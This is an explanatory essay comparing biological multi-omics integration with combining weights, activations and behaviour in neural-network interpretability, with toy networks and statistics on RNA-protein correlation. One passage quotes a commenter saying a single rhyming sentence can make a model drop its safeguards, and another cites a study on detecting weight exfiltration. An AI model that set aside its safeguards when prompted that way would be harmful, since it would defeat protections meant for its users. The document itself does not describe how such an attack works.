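# Multi-omics integration as a model for combining evidence about a neural network's internals

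## Molecular layers in biology and three kinds of evidence about a network

In multi-omics, biologists measure several kinds of molecule in the same organism, tissue or cell and analyse the measurements together. The name comes from the shared ending of genomics, transcriptomics, proteomics and metabolomics, each of which studies one kind of molecule. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, also have several kinds of evidence: the numbers that a network learned in training, the numbers that it computes while it runs, and its outputs. Nobody yet knows whether the biologists' ways of combining evidence would help to explain a network. The answer depends partly on what in a network corresponds to what in a cell, which is not obvious.

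An *evidence layer* is one kind of measurement of a system, such as RNA levels in a cell. *Integration* means analysing several evidence layers from the same system together to explain or predict something about it.

### What biologists measure

The genome is all the genetic material in a cell. Biologists sequence it to get the order of the four chemical letters of DNA, then annotate the result by marking which stretches code for proteins, which regulate other stretches, and which nobody has characterised. *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-Omics Data Acquisition and Analysis* (Hemme, Atoyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the genome as largely static. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same person carry nearly the same DNA, so the genome alone cannot explain why they differ.

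When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA. The transcriptome is the set of these copies in a cell at a particular time and under particular conditions, and biologists count them, again by sequencing. Many of the copies serve as templates for proteins, which make up the proteome. Biologists identify and weigh proteins by mass spectrometry, which sorts molecular fragments by mass and charge. Cells often modify proteins chemically after making them, and RNA counts do not show these changes, which is one reason RNA levels are an imperfect guide to protein levels. The metabolome consists of the small molecules, such as sugars and lipids, that a cell's chemical reactions use and produce. Since proteins carry out many of those reactions, the metabolome gives some indication of which proteins are active and how active they are.

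These layers also change at different speeds. According to Hemme and colleagues, metabolites change within seconds or minutes, RNA within minutes or hours, and proteins over hours or days. A single tissue sample therefore reflects both very recent events and older ones.

Genome-wide association studies show the limits of a single layer of evidence. Biologists compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common among those with a disease. When such a variant lies between two genes, the DNA sequence alone doesn't explain how it is linked to the disease. If carriers of the variant also have less RNA from a neighbouring gene, and less of the corresponding protein, the biologists have a candidate mechanism. Hemme and colleagues list this pairing of association studies with RNA or protein data among the standard types of multi-omics study. Protein measurements alone would also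 be insufficient, because a low protein level could be a cause of the disease or a result of it.

### What researchers can measure in a network

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Here is a complete one, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers in these formulas that training sets and that stay fixed while the network runs: the unwritten 1s that multiply the inputs, the −1 in the middle line, and the 1 and −2 in the last. The intermediate quantities h₁ and h₂ are *neurons*, and their values for a given input are *activations*. *Behaviour* is what the network outputs across a stated set of inputs, which here can be all four.

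| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Even in this toy network, behaviour does not reveal the weights or activations. Doubling every number in the formula for h₂ and replacing the −2 in the last line with −1 changes both but leaves every output the same. Activations can also mislead. Someone who recorded them only for inputs with a single 1 would always see h₂ at zero and might conclude that it does nothing. The weights fully determine what this network does, and a reader can work through them by hand. A language model (a network trained to continue text) has billions of weights, spread over dozens of successive stages of computation, or *network layers*, which is too many for anyone to work through this way.

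Researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses this access and argues that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares the access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

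Researchers can also change the numbers. *Ablation* means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what changes, much as a geneticist knocks out a gene. In the toy network, setting h₂ to zero raises the output for two 1s from 0 to 2 and leaves the other outputs unchanged, so h₂ cancels the response when both inputs are on. *Activation patching* means replacing an activation with its value from another run. If the input is a single 1 but h₂ is given the value 1 that it has when both inputs are 1, the output falls from 1 to −1. Ablating h₂ in that same run would have changed nothing, because h₂ was already zero. The two interventions can therefore give different impressions of the same neuron.

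In larger networks, a single neuron is rarely a good unit of analysis. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, prefer the term *feature* for a direction or pattern in activations that they treat as one meaningful unit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a feature in a vision model that responds to curves. It also describes the main problem, the *polysemantic* neuron, which responds to several concepts that may be unrelated.

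One explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative can represent three features with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The test for a feature multiplies its direction by the activations, number by number, and adds the products. When only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C give −0.5, so the features can be told apart. When A and B occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give only 0.5. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so a researcher who looked at it alone would not learn much.

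A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, separate model that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations *a* as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. A common training rule penalises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which breaks up a state, a *transcoder* uses the same kind of dictionary to break up a step of computation. Researchers train it to predict the output of one component of the network from that component's input, using a few features at a time. Both methods get their features from a model fitted to the network, so the features are closer to estimates than to instrument readings.

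### What plays the part of the genome?

The obvious analogy between the two fields compares a network's weights to the genome, but an alternative uses the training data instead.

| In biology | If the weights are the genome | If the training data is the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Training data |
| Development from egg to adult | No counterpart | Training |
| RNA and protein | Activations | Activations, in a network whose weights belong to the grown body |
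| Phenotype (observable traits) | Behaviour | Behaviour |

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tries both assignments in experiments on networks that reproduce. In one set-up, the genome is a text that trains the offspring, and training counts as development. In another, the weights are the genome, and the offspring inherits a mutated copy of them.

A network's weights resemble a genome in time scale. The weights are the same in every run, as DNA is nearly the same in every cell of a body, while activations depend on the input roughly as RNA and protein depend on a cell's conditions. The network also uses its weights at every step, just as a cell keeps using its DNA.

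The analogy fits less well for structure. *Model Medicine* (2026) points out that DNA has a hierarchy, in which HOX genes lay out the basic body plan and have changed little over hundreds of millions of years, while regulatory regions control which genes each tissue uses. It claims that language models have no such hierarchy because every weight takes part equally in every computation. That is too strong, since many current models send each piece of text through only a fraction of their weights. Still, a weight matrix has no equivalent of the gene boundaries that a cell's machinery recognises. The metabolome also has no clear counterpart in a network, because computing with an activation does not use it up the way a cell uses up its sugars.

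The case for training data as the counterpart of the genome depends on what a genome specifies. Hemme and colleagues call the genome the blueprint of the cell, but *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) rejects that picture. It points out that when a limb develops, only the precursors of bone and of the inner skin exist at first, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. The DNA contains no list of where each cell goes, just as a body of training text contains no list of weights, which instead come out of a long process that the text drives. This seems right, but data alone does not determine the weights. The same text gives a different network under a different architecture or learning rule, which is why Hintze's text genome includes the program that builds and trains the offspring. A finished network also does not use its training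 data when it runs, apart from whatever it has memorised.

Other writers assign the biological roles differently. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, treat training as evolution, with text as the environment. *Higher Structures in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the structural plan from which a program generates a network as the genome. In *PhyloLM* (2024), which reconstructs family trees of language models, a gene is a stretch of context, an allele (a variant of a gene) is the word fragment that a model produces next, and the model is a population. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a family tree, from 305 models, but its "DNA" is a short list of numbers that summarises how a model behaves, which in a multi-omics study would be a summary of the phenotype.

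In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) make the comparison in the other direction, proposing that the genome is like a neural network, with weights learned through evolution and decoded during development. They argue this because most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits, which would be unexpected if the genome were a list of instructions.

These comparisons to the genome probably can't all be right together, but they don't need to be, because each writer picks the property of the genome that matters for their purpose, whether that is descent, construction or usefulness for telling lineages apart. The weights are the more practical choice for explaining one finished network. Researchers can measure them in the same object as the activations and the behaviour, whereas the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data. Where that data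 is available, it could serve as a further layer of evidence about the network's history.

### What interpretability has already borrowed

The field has used biological terms from the start, beginning with "neuron", and they have not always helped. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that because biological neurons are real objects that scientists can isolate and measure, the word encouraged researchers to assume that an artificial neuron must also have a meaning of its own. Polysemantic neurons show that this assumption was wrong, though it is difficult to establish how much the word was to blame. Anyone who looks for "genes" in a weight matrix also risks assuming that the network has parts that match the biological term.

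The idea of a model organism has been more useful to borrow from biology. Biologists study fruit flies and mice because they know them well and can experiment on them freely. Interpretability researchers use the term for networks that are small enough to understand, or that were deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity, so that they can check a method against the right answer. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a small transformer (the design behind most language models) and translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Every quantity in its theory can be observed in this setup, but its predictions for commercial models have to rely on proxies. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on the method that produced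 it, so a tool's success on one may be due to how that network was trained.

*Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes mainstream interpretability as biological because researchers dissect models into features and circuits, which are networks of connected features. The essay criticises this approach for yielding millions of parts and an astronomical number of possible circuits. It recommends that more people look, as physicists do, for a few variables that summarise the whole, such as temperature and pressure in a gas. A commenter objected that if a single rhyming sentence can get a model to drop its safeguards, an explanation that averages over millions of weights will miss the event that matters. This objection is also relevant to multi-omics, whose statistical methods often compress thousands of measurements into a handful of hidden variables.

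Simon and colleagues want both a biology and a physics of neural networks. Interpretability would be the biology, and the physics would be a mathematical theory of training that they call "learning mechanics". The study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be its psychology, which interpretability would connect to the physics. They also hope that a theory of training will do for networks what evolution did for biology, and they adapt the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher whom they credit with the comparison, made the same case to Quanta Magazine (2025). If she is right, researchers will not be able to explain everything about a finished network from its weights, activations and behaviour, however well they combine them, because the reason a part exists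 may lie in an earlier stage of training.

Nobody appears to have developed the multi-omics comparison. Work that mentions both subjects usually uses neural networks to analyse molecular data. For example, *Beyond the black box with biologically informed neural networks* (Selby, Sprang and colleagues, 2025) discusses such networks whose structure encodes biological knowledge. The closest work on neural networks themselves may be *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), which proposes treating the weights of the many published models as a type of data in their own right. Integration would need at least one more layer of evidence besides the weights.

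### What the comparison has to answer

Combining RNA and protein data is useful in biology because neither determines the other. A network's activations can be computed from its weights and input, so it is unclear what integration would add. It is also unclear what should count as a *sample*, meaning one row of the data table. A multi-omics study has a row for each patient or cell. A single network can have a row for each input, but its weights are the same in every row, so they cannot correlate with anything.

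It is also an open question whether researchers can divide a weight matrix into pieces that they can tie to particular activations and outputs, and whether a learned feature should be named the way a gene is if a second sparse autoencoder might learn a different dictionary. When a network's activations and behaviour support different conclusions, researchers have to decide which of the two is the outcome that the rest of the evidence should explain.

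Biologists rely on statistics partly because they cannot alter every molecule in a patient at will. Researchers can alter any component of a neural network, so perhaps they should skip the statistics and experiment directly. Even if the statistics are worth keeping, it remains to be shown that combining three kinds of evidence gives more accurate answers than using the best one alone, because a second measurement that repeats the errors of the first makes researchers more confident but no more accurate.

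## How far one layer determines the next

A gene with more RNA usually has more protein too, but the relationship is loose. Buccitelli and Selbach (2020), in *mRNAs, proteins and the emerging principles of gene expression control*, call the two measurements "useful non-redundant readouts". In a neural network, by contrast, the weights and input determine the activations. Whether multi-omics methods carry over depends partly on why RNA predicts protein only loosely, and on whether those reasons have an equivalent in a network.

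### Why RNA is only a moderate guide to protein

According to *System wide analyses have underestimated protein abundances and the importance of transcription*, four rates set the amount of a protein in a mammalian cell: how fast the cell copies the gene into RNA, breaks down the RNA, translates RNA into protein and breaks down the protein. An RNA count reflects only the first two.

Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, write the standard model for a single gene as

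dP/dt = τM − δP

For a given gene, let M be the number of RNA copies in the cell and P the number of protein molecules. Each RNA copy yields τ proteins per hour, and the cell loses a fraction δ of the protein per hour. When production and loss balance, P = (τ/δ)M. Suppose two genes have 10 RNA copies each. One makes 100 proteins per copy per hour and loses 10% of its protein per hour, so it settles at 10,000 molecules. The other makes 20 per copy per hour and loses 1%, so it settles at 20,000. If τ and δ were the same for every gene, RNA would predict protein perfectly, but they vary. Vogel and Marcotte (2012), in *Insights into the regulation of protein abundance from proteomic and transcriptomic analyses*, warn that biologists often assume the cell makes an abundant protein quickly, when the protein may just be very stable.

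Production and loss also need time to balance. Vogel and Marcotte give average half-lives in mammalian cells of 2.6 to 7 hours for RNA and 46 hours for protein. A day after a cell switches off a gene, less than 10% of the RNA remains, but about 70% of the protein does, even if the cell has made no more of it.

Cells also counteract changes in RNA, which biologists call buffering. Many proteins work in complexes, which need their subunits in fixed proportions, and cells tend to degrade surplus subunits. Heller, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Protein buffering of aneuploidy is driven by coordinated factors*, studied cancer cells that had gained or lost copies of a gene. In 38 to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the cell had gained or lost copies, the protein level changed less than the gene count would suggest. In another 26 to 41%, it changed in the opposite direction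 to the gene count. *Widespread Post-transcriptional Attenuation of Genomic Copy-Number Variation in Cancer* reports buffering in a smaller share of proteins, 23 to 33%, and notes that measurement error may account for some of it. The strength of buffering also varies. Perl, Ushakov and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced changes in protein compared to mRNA levels across non-proliferating tissues*, found that protein levels differed less than RNA levels between nearly all the pairs of mouse tissues they compared, but they did not find this between types of human cancer cell line.

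"The correlation between RNA and protein" can mean two things. Biologists can compare genes within one sample, to see whether those with more RNA also have more protein, or compare samples for one gene, to see whether those with more of its RNA also have more of its protein. Jarnuczak, Najgebauer and colleagues (2021) did both with 134 cancer cell lines in *An integrated landscape of protein expression in human cancer*. The median correlation was 0.58 across genes within a cell line and 0.31 across cell lines for a single gene.

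In *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues*, Franks, Airoldi and Slavov (2017) picked 100 genes whose RNA and protein levels were unrelated across 12 tissues. After they scaled each gene's RNA by its typical ratio of protein to RNA, the correlation over all the genes and tissues together was 0.89. It was this high because some proteins are abundant in every tissue and others are scarce in every tissue, and these differences are much larger than the variation between tissues. For comparing patients, the relevant correlation is the one across samples for each gene.

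### How much of the gap is measurement error

Proteins are hard to measure. Biologists cut them into fragments and run these through a mass spectrometer, which misses some more or less at random. A scarce protein yields few fragments, so missing one or two makes a large difference to its measurement.

*Experimental reproducibility limits the correlation between mRNA and protein abundances* (Upadhya and Ryan, 2022) examines this limit using 13 studies, ten of tumours, two of cancer cell lines and one of healthy tissue. For each gene in each study, Upadhya and Ryan correlated RNA with protein across the samples, then took the median over the genes. The results ranged from 0.21 to 0.55, with a median of 0.43 over the studies. Three of the studies had also measured the proteins of some samples twice, so Upadhya and Ryan could correlate the two sets of protein measurements.

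| Samples | How the two protein measurements differed | Median correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer cell lines | Same laboratory, one year apart | 0.72 |
| Ovarian tumours | Two laboratories | 0.57 |
| Colon tumours | Two mass-spectrometry techniques | 0.28 |

If a protein measurement agrees this poorly with a repeat of itself, RNA can't be expected to agree with it very well either. The correlation between repeated measurements of the same quantity is its *reliability*, and the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out more than a century ago how low reliability shrinks a correlation:

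observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of RNA × reliability of protein)

Independent errors make each measurement vary more without making the two vary together, so they lower the correlation. In the ovarian tumours, the observed correlation was 0.41 and the reliability of the protein measurements was 0.57. If the RNA measurements were perfect, the true correlation would be 0.41/√0.57, or about 0.54. This figure is only an illustration, because both inputs are medians over thousands of genes and the result may not hold for any particular gene. Both inputs are also rank correlations, for which the formula is approximate.

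RNA measurements also contain errors. Upadhya and Ryan compared two sets of RNA measurements from the same 382 cancer cell lines and found a median agreement of 0.75. Using that figure for the ovarian tumours would raise the estimated correlation between RNA and protein to about 0.63. The share of the variation in protein that RNA accounts for is the square of the correlation, so it would rise from 17% as observed to 29% with the protein correction and 39% with both corrections. On these numbers, measurement error hides much of the relationship between RNA and protein, but most of the variation in protein still comes from something other than RNA.

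Csárdi and colleagues got a much higher figure for yeast, using 58 sets of RNA and protein measurements from cells growing under nearly the same conditions. Measurements from separate studies typically correlated at 0.62 for RNA and 0.57 for protein, so even a perfect relationship between RNA and protein would have shown up as a correlation of about 0.6. The median they observed was 0.54. A fuller statistical model, which allowed for shared errors and for the tendency of instruments to miss scarce proteins, estimated the true correlation at 0.93. But this is a correlation across genes in one kind of cell, so it can't substitute for the correlation across patients. The high correlation also doesn't mean that translation is unimportant. Yeast translates its abundant RNAs faster than its scarce ones, which turns a roughly 10,000-fold range of RNA levels into a million-fold range of protein levels.

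Across human tissues, Franks and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.29 between RNA and protein levels, which corresponds to 8% of the variation. After they corrected for measurement reliability, the data were consistent with RNA accounting for about half. They had little confidence in this figure because a large correction magnifies any error in the reliability estimates.

Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in repeated measurements are independent, but they often aren't. In the yeast data, repeats within one study correlated at 0.93 for protein and 0.97 for RNA, far more strongly than separate studies did. This is because a laboratory that repeats its procedure also repeats its biases. Using 0.93 as the reliability would therefore barely change the estimated correlation between RNA and protein.

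Even so, there is good evidence that regulation matters. In *Bacterial stress responses lower mRNA–protein level correlations*, Süer, Arnoux and colleagues (2026) exposed three species of disease-causing bacteria to ten kinds of stress, such as acid and lack of oxygen. The correlation between mRNA and protein levels across genes varied from 0.48 to 0.76 with species and conditions, although repeated protein measurements agreed at 0.89 to 0.96. Those repeats came from one project and may share a bias, but a constant bias would not explain why the correlation was lowest under the stresses that changed the activity of the most genes. *Activating Cancer Hallmarks through Changes in mRNA/Protein Regulation* makes a similar argument about tumours and normal tissue, where the correlations shift for thousands of genes.

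Measurement error and regulation contribute in different proportions for different genes. When Upadhya and Ryan adjusted for reliability, RNA no longer predicted protein unusually well for metabolic genes, so the strong correlations reported in earlier studies may simply reflect proteins that are easier to measure. Earlier researchers had concluded that cells regulate these genes mainly through their RNA. Large complexes such as the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, still had low correlations after the adjustment, as expected from buffering.

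### In a network, determination runs one way

In the rate equation, RNA fails to fix protein partly because τ and δ differ between genes and biologists rarely know them for the sample in hand. The corresponding constants in a network are its weights, and a researcher with access to the model has all of them. Take a second toy network, again with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

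y = w₂ · h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the rows of W₁ are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and w₂ is (1, −1). For non-negative inputs, h₁ is x₁, h₂ is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂ (or zero if it doesn't), and y is h₁ − h₂, so the network returns the smaller input. Now suppose we double the second row of W₁, to (2, −2), and halve the second entry of w₂, to −0.5.

| | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
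|---|---|---|
| Activations with the original weights | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Output with the original weights | 1 | 1 |
| Activations with the changed weights | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Output with the changed weights | 1 | 1 |

The weights and input determine the activations, and the activations determine the output once the remaining weights are known. The output does not determine the activations or the weights. An output of 1 is compatible with activations of (3, 2) and of (1, 0), and in the first toy network, the changed weights give the same output as the original ones for every input. The activations from a single run do not determine the weights either, because with the input (3, 1), a first row of (0, 3) would produce the same h₁ as (1, 0). Someone who recorded the activations for enough different inputs could solve for the rows of W₁.

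Information theory has a compact way to put the forward direction. If H stands for the uncertainty that remains about one thing once others are known, then

H(activations | weights, input) = 0

A researcher who has a network's weights and input can in principle calculate its activations, so recording them adds no information. Treating the weights and activations as independent evidence would count the same information twice. Protein measurements are different because they can correct or extend conclusions drawn from RNA.

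Activations are still worth recording because they make information easier to use. In the toy network, h₂ is above zero exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂, which is easy to check from the inputs themselves. It is much harder to work out from a language model's weights and input text whether the model represents a sentence as sarcastic, because that takes billions of multiplications and additions. The activations are the results of that arithmetic, so a simple test on them may be enough to find the answer. Similarly, a long number determines its prime factors, but having a list of them can save an enormous amount of work.

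A second evidence layer can therefore only make it easier for a researcher with full access to a network to learn facts that the weights and inputs already determine. Weights have an advantage here because they also determine what the network would do with inputs that nobody has tried.

### Where error comes back

The relationship between weights and activations holds for the raw numbers, but interpretability researchers often work with features from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations only approximately. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs (3, 2) as (3, 1.5) in the second toy network with its original weights. The reconstructed activations would produce an output of 1.5 instead of 1, because the features leave out something the network uses.

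Unlike most laboratory noise, this error is the same every time a trained autoencoder gets the same activations. Repeated readings therefore agree perfectly, so their reliability is 1 and Spearman's formula makes no correction. The yeast laboratories had a milder version of this problem, with repeats that agreed well because they shared a bias. Researchers who study networks can at least measure the error by subtracting the rebuilt activations from the originals, whereas biologists have no true protein levels to compare with their measurements.

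Behaviour can be partly random. A language model's last step scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the scores are converted to probabilities. The program running the model either always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the activations determine the probabilities but not the text. If a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time, a researcher who estimates that rate from ten attempts will have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. More draws reduce the error, and a researcher with direct access to the scores can calculate the next token's probabilities without sampling.

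Greedy decoding can give different text on different runs, though in theory it shouldn't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. The number format BF16, common in language models, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and so does then adding 0.0027. On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, the order of additions depends partly on how many requests are being handled together.

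Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how this affects behaviour. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. With a 32-bit format, the variation on that test disappeared. In one example, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. Once two runs choose different words, the rest of their output can differ, which is why models that write out long chains of reasoning were affected most.

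Tiny differences in the scores are common in ordinary use. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, with Llama 3.1 8B. When they changed which prompts vLLM processed together, the scores matched to the last bit in 177 of 296 comparisons. When they compared generating a response token by token with reading the same text in one pass, only 53 of 384 matched. Most of these differences are not random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical bits from separate machines by keeping the hardware type, software, number format and a few other settings the same. The exceptions came from routines in which the order of additions depends on timing. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the GPUs' results bit for bit.

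Weights and input therefore determine the activations only if the numerical set-up is also fixed. Qin and colleagues include this condition in their definition of deterministic inference, and their system passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. Developers have begun to remove the variation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines whose results do not depend on a request's position in a batch, with negligible slowdown during text generation.

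The variation inside the network is small by biological standards. The largest shifts that Cankaya reports from major software updates were 1 to 5% of the size of the activations. Two lists of activations that differ by 5% have a cosine similarity, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, of at least 0.998. The 0.57 for ovarian proteins is a different statistic, but a gap would remain whichever statistic was used. However, a small shift in the scores can change which of two closely scored words the network picks, so its text can vary much more than its activations.

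Outsiders who study a closed model see its text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not its weights or activations. They also can't control the numerical set-up. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's service over thousands of completions with fixed random seeds, which should have made the random draws repeatable. The outputs still diverged occasionally, mostly at a small number of positions in the text. Averaging over many queries would reduce that noise but would not reveal the activations. Activations would give an outsider new information, as protein levels do for a biologist who has measured only RNA.

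## How biologists combine molecular layers statistically

RNA levels predict protein levels only loosely, so biologists often measure both and analyse the measurements together. The simplest approach is to test pairs of variables, for instance whether people with a certain DNA variant have more RNA from a certain gene. Argelaguet, Velten and colleagues (2018) note in *Multi‐Omics Factor Analysis* that such tests give many separate links but no overall picture of how the samples differ. Most integration methods try to provide that picture, or to predict something from all the layers at once.

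### At what stage to combine them

Suppose a laboratory has RNA and protein measurements from the same tumours and wants to predict which tumours will respond to a drug. With early integration, it joins the two tables into one long row per tumour and trains a single model on the result. With intermediate integration, it compresses each table into a few numbers per tumour, then combines those. With late integration, it trains one model on the RNA and another on the protein, then averages their predictions or takes a vote. Hierarchical integration follows the order in which cells make the molecules, so the model's summary of the protein data also uses its summary of the RNA data. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models* (Muneer, Waqas and colleagues, 2026) reviews all four.

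| Integration | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | All variables in one wide table | One model of the whole table | Too many variables for the number of samples |
| Intermediate | A compressed version of each evidence layer | A joint summary of each sample, often with a prediction | The summary may have no biological meaning |
| Late | Each evidence layer separately | One prediction per evidence layer, then a combined one | It misses interactions between evidence layers |
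| Hierarchical | Evidence layers in biological order | A summary or prediction that follows that order | It depends on what biologists already know |

The leukaemia data that Argelaguet and colleagues used show the difficulty with early integration. The data cover 200 patients and 9,627 variables: 5,000 RNAs, 4,248 sites of DNA methylation (a chemical mark that affects which genes a cell uses), 310 drug responses and 69 mutations. With so many variables and so few patients, a model can easily find a combination that fits these patients by chance and fails on new ones. The mutations would also make up less than 1% of the columns, however important they were. *Supervised multiple kernel learning approaches for multi-omics data integration* makes the general point that early integration favours whichever layer has the most variables. Early integration also needs complete data for each patient,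 and patients often lack some measurements.

Late integration handles missing data well, because a patient without protein data still gets a prediction from the RNA. But it misses effects that depend on a combination of layers. Suppose a drug works only in tumours that have either a certain mutation or a high level of a certain protein, but not both, and that all four combinations are equally common. Half of the tumours with the mutation respond, as do half of those without it, and the same is true of the protein. A model trained on only one measurement can therefore do no better than predict a 50% chance of response for every tumour. Averaging the two models' predictions still gives 50%, even though the two measurements together determine the response.

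Intermediate integration can in principle find such combinations, but it usually assumes that a small set of hidden variables can describe all the evidence layers. *Ten quick tips for avoiding pitfalls in multi-omics data integration analyses* warns that learning can become unbalanced when the layers are too different to be described by the same few variables.

In hierarchical integration, the model computes a summary H₁ from the first evidence layer, X₁, and then uses it for the second:

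H₁ = f₁(X₁)

H₂ = f₂(X₂, H₁)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are usually small neural networks, though older statistical versions exist. One of these, iBAG, models how the number of copies of a gene affects its RNA. *From Genomics Alterations to Expression Dynamics* presents gINTomics, a recent tool that also models how changes in the genome affect RNA. Many hierarchical methods take their links from databases of which molecules affect which, so a link missing from the database will probably be missing from the result.

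### What the datasets have in common

The choice also depends on whether the datasets share samples, variables, both or neither. *Diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data* (Xu and McCord, 2022) uses the terms for these cases from *Computational principles and challenges in single-cell data integration* (Argelaguet, Cuomo and colleagues, 2021). The definitions here follow *Omics data integration in computational biology* (Fouché and Zinovyev, 2023).

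| Integration | Same samples? | Same variables? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | No | Yes | RNA from two groups of patients |
| Vertical | Yes | No | RNA and protein from one group of patients |
| Diagonal | No | No | RNA from some cells, methylation from others |
| Mosaic | Some | Some | RNA and protein from some cells, RNA and methylation from others |

These terms are independent of the distinction between early, intermediate and late integration, which mostly concerns vertical integration. Reviews don't all use the terms the same way. Muneer and colleagues, for example, use "horizontal integration" for cases where groups of patients have overlapping but not identical sets of measurements, which is closer to what Fouché and Zinovyev call mosaic integration.

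The main purpose of horizontal integration is to remove batch effects, the differences that come from laboratories, instruments or procedures. A method can also remove real biological differences. Fouché and Zinovyev point out that moving every cell to the same point would mix two datasets perfectly but erase all the biological information in them. Two datasets that share no cell types shouldn't mix at all, so good mixing alone is poor evidence that the integration worked.

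Vertical integration has the firmest basis, since biologists know which RNA profile belongs with which protein profile. With single cells, they often can't get such matched data. Zhou, Cao and Lu (2025), in *Securing diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data against ambiguous mapping*, explain that some techniques cut up a cell's DNA, which rules out a second DNA measurement on that cell. Newer techniques can take certain pairs of measurements from one cell, but in many older datasets the different measurements come from different cells. Mosaic integration can use an evidence layer that datasets share. If two sets of cells both have RNA measurements, biologists can compare the cells by their RNA and then relate the protein data from one set to the methylation data from the other. Diagonal integration has no shared layer for making this comparison.

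### How diagonal integration goes wrong

A diagonal method has to match cells by the overall shape of the data. In simplified form, it measures the distances between cells within each dataset, then looks for a matching that preserves them. Suppose an RNA dataset has one cell each from an early, a middle and a late stage of development. The early and middle cells are 1 unit apart, as are the middle and late cells, and the early and late cells are 2 units apart. A methylation dataset has three different cells, P, Q and R. P and Q are 1 unit apart, as are Q and R, and P and R are 2 units apart.

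Matching early, middle and late with P, Q and R preserves every distance, but so does matching them with R, Q and P. If the second order is wrong, a biologist who relied on it would link the RNA of early cells to the methylation of late ones and could not detect the mistake from the fit. One known pair, such as early and P, would be enough to identify the correct order. Unequal gaps could also identify it. If the gaps were 1 and 3 in both datasets, only one order would fit.

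Real data can be just as ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the cell cycle, in which a cell grows, copies its DNA, divides and starts again. The stages form a circle in each dataset, and a method can rotate one circle against the other by any angle without making the fit worse.

Xu and McCord tested how often this sort of error happens. They took RNA measurements from single cells of the mouse cortex and split the genes into two groups, which they treated as two kinds of measurement. Because both groups were measured in the same cells, they knew the correct matches. They tried six diagonal methods in five scenarios with seven cell types. The methods separated the cell types within each group and brought the two groups together without a visible gap, but every method matched the wrong cell types in at least one scenario.

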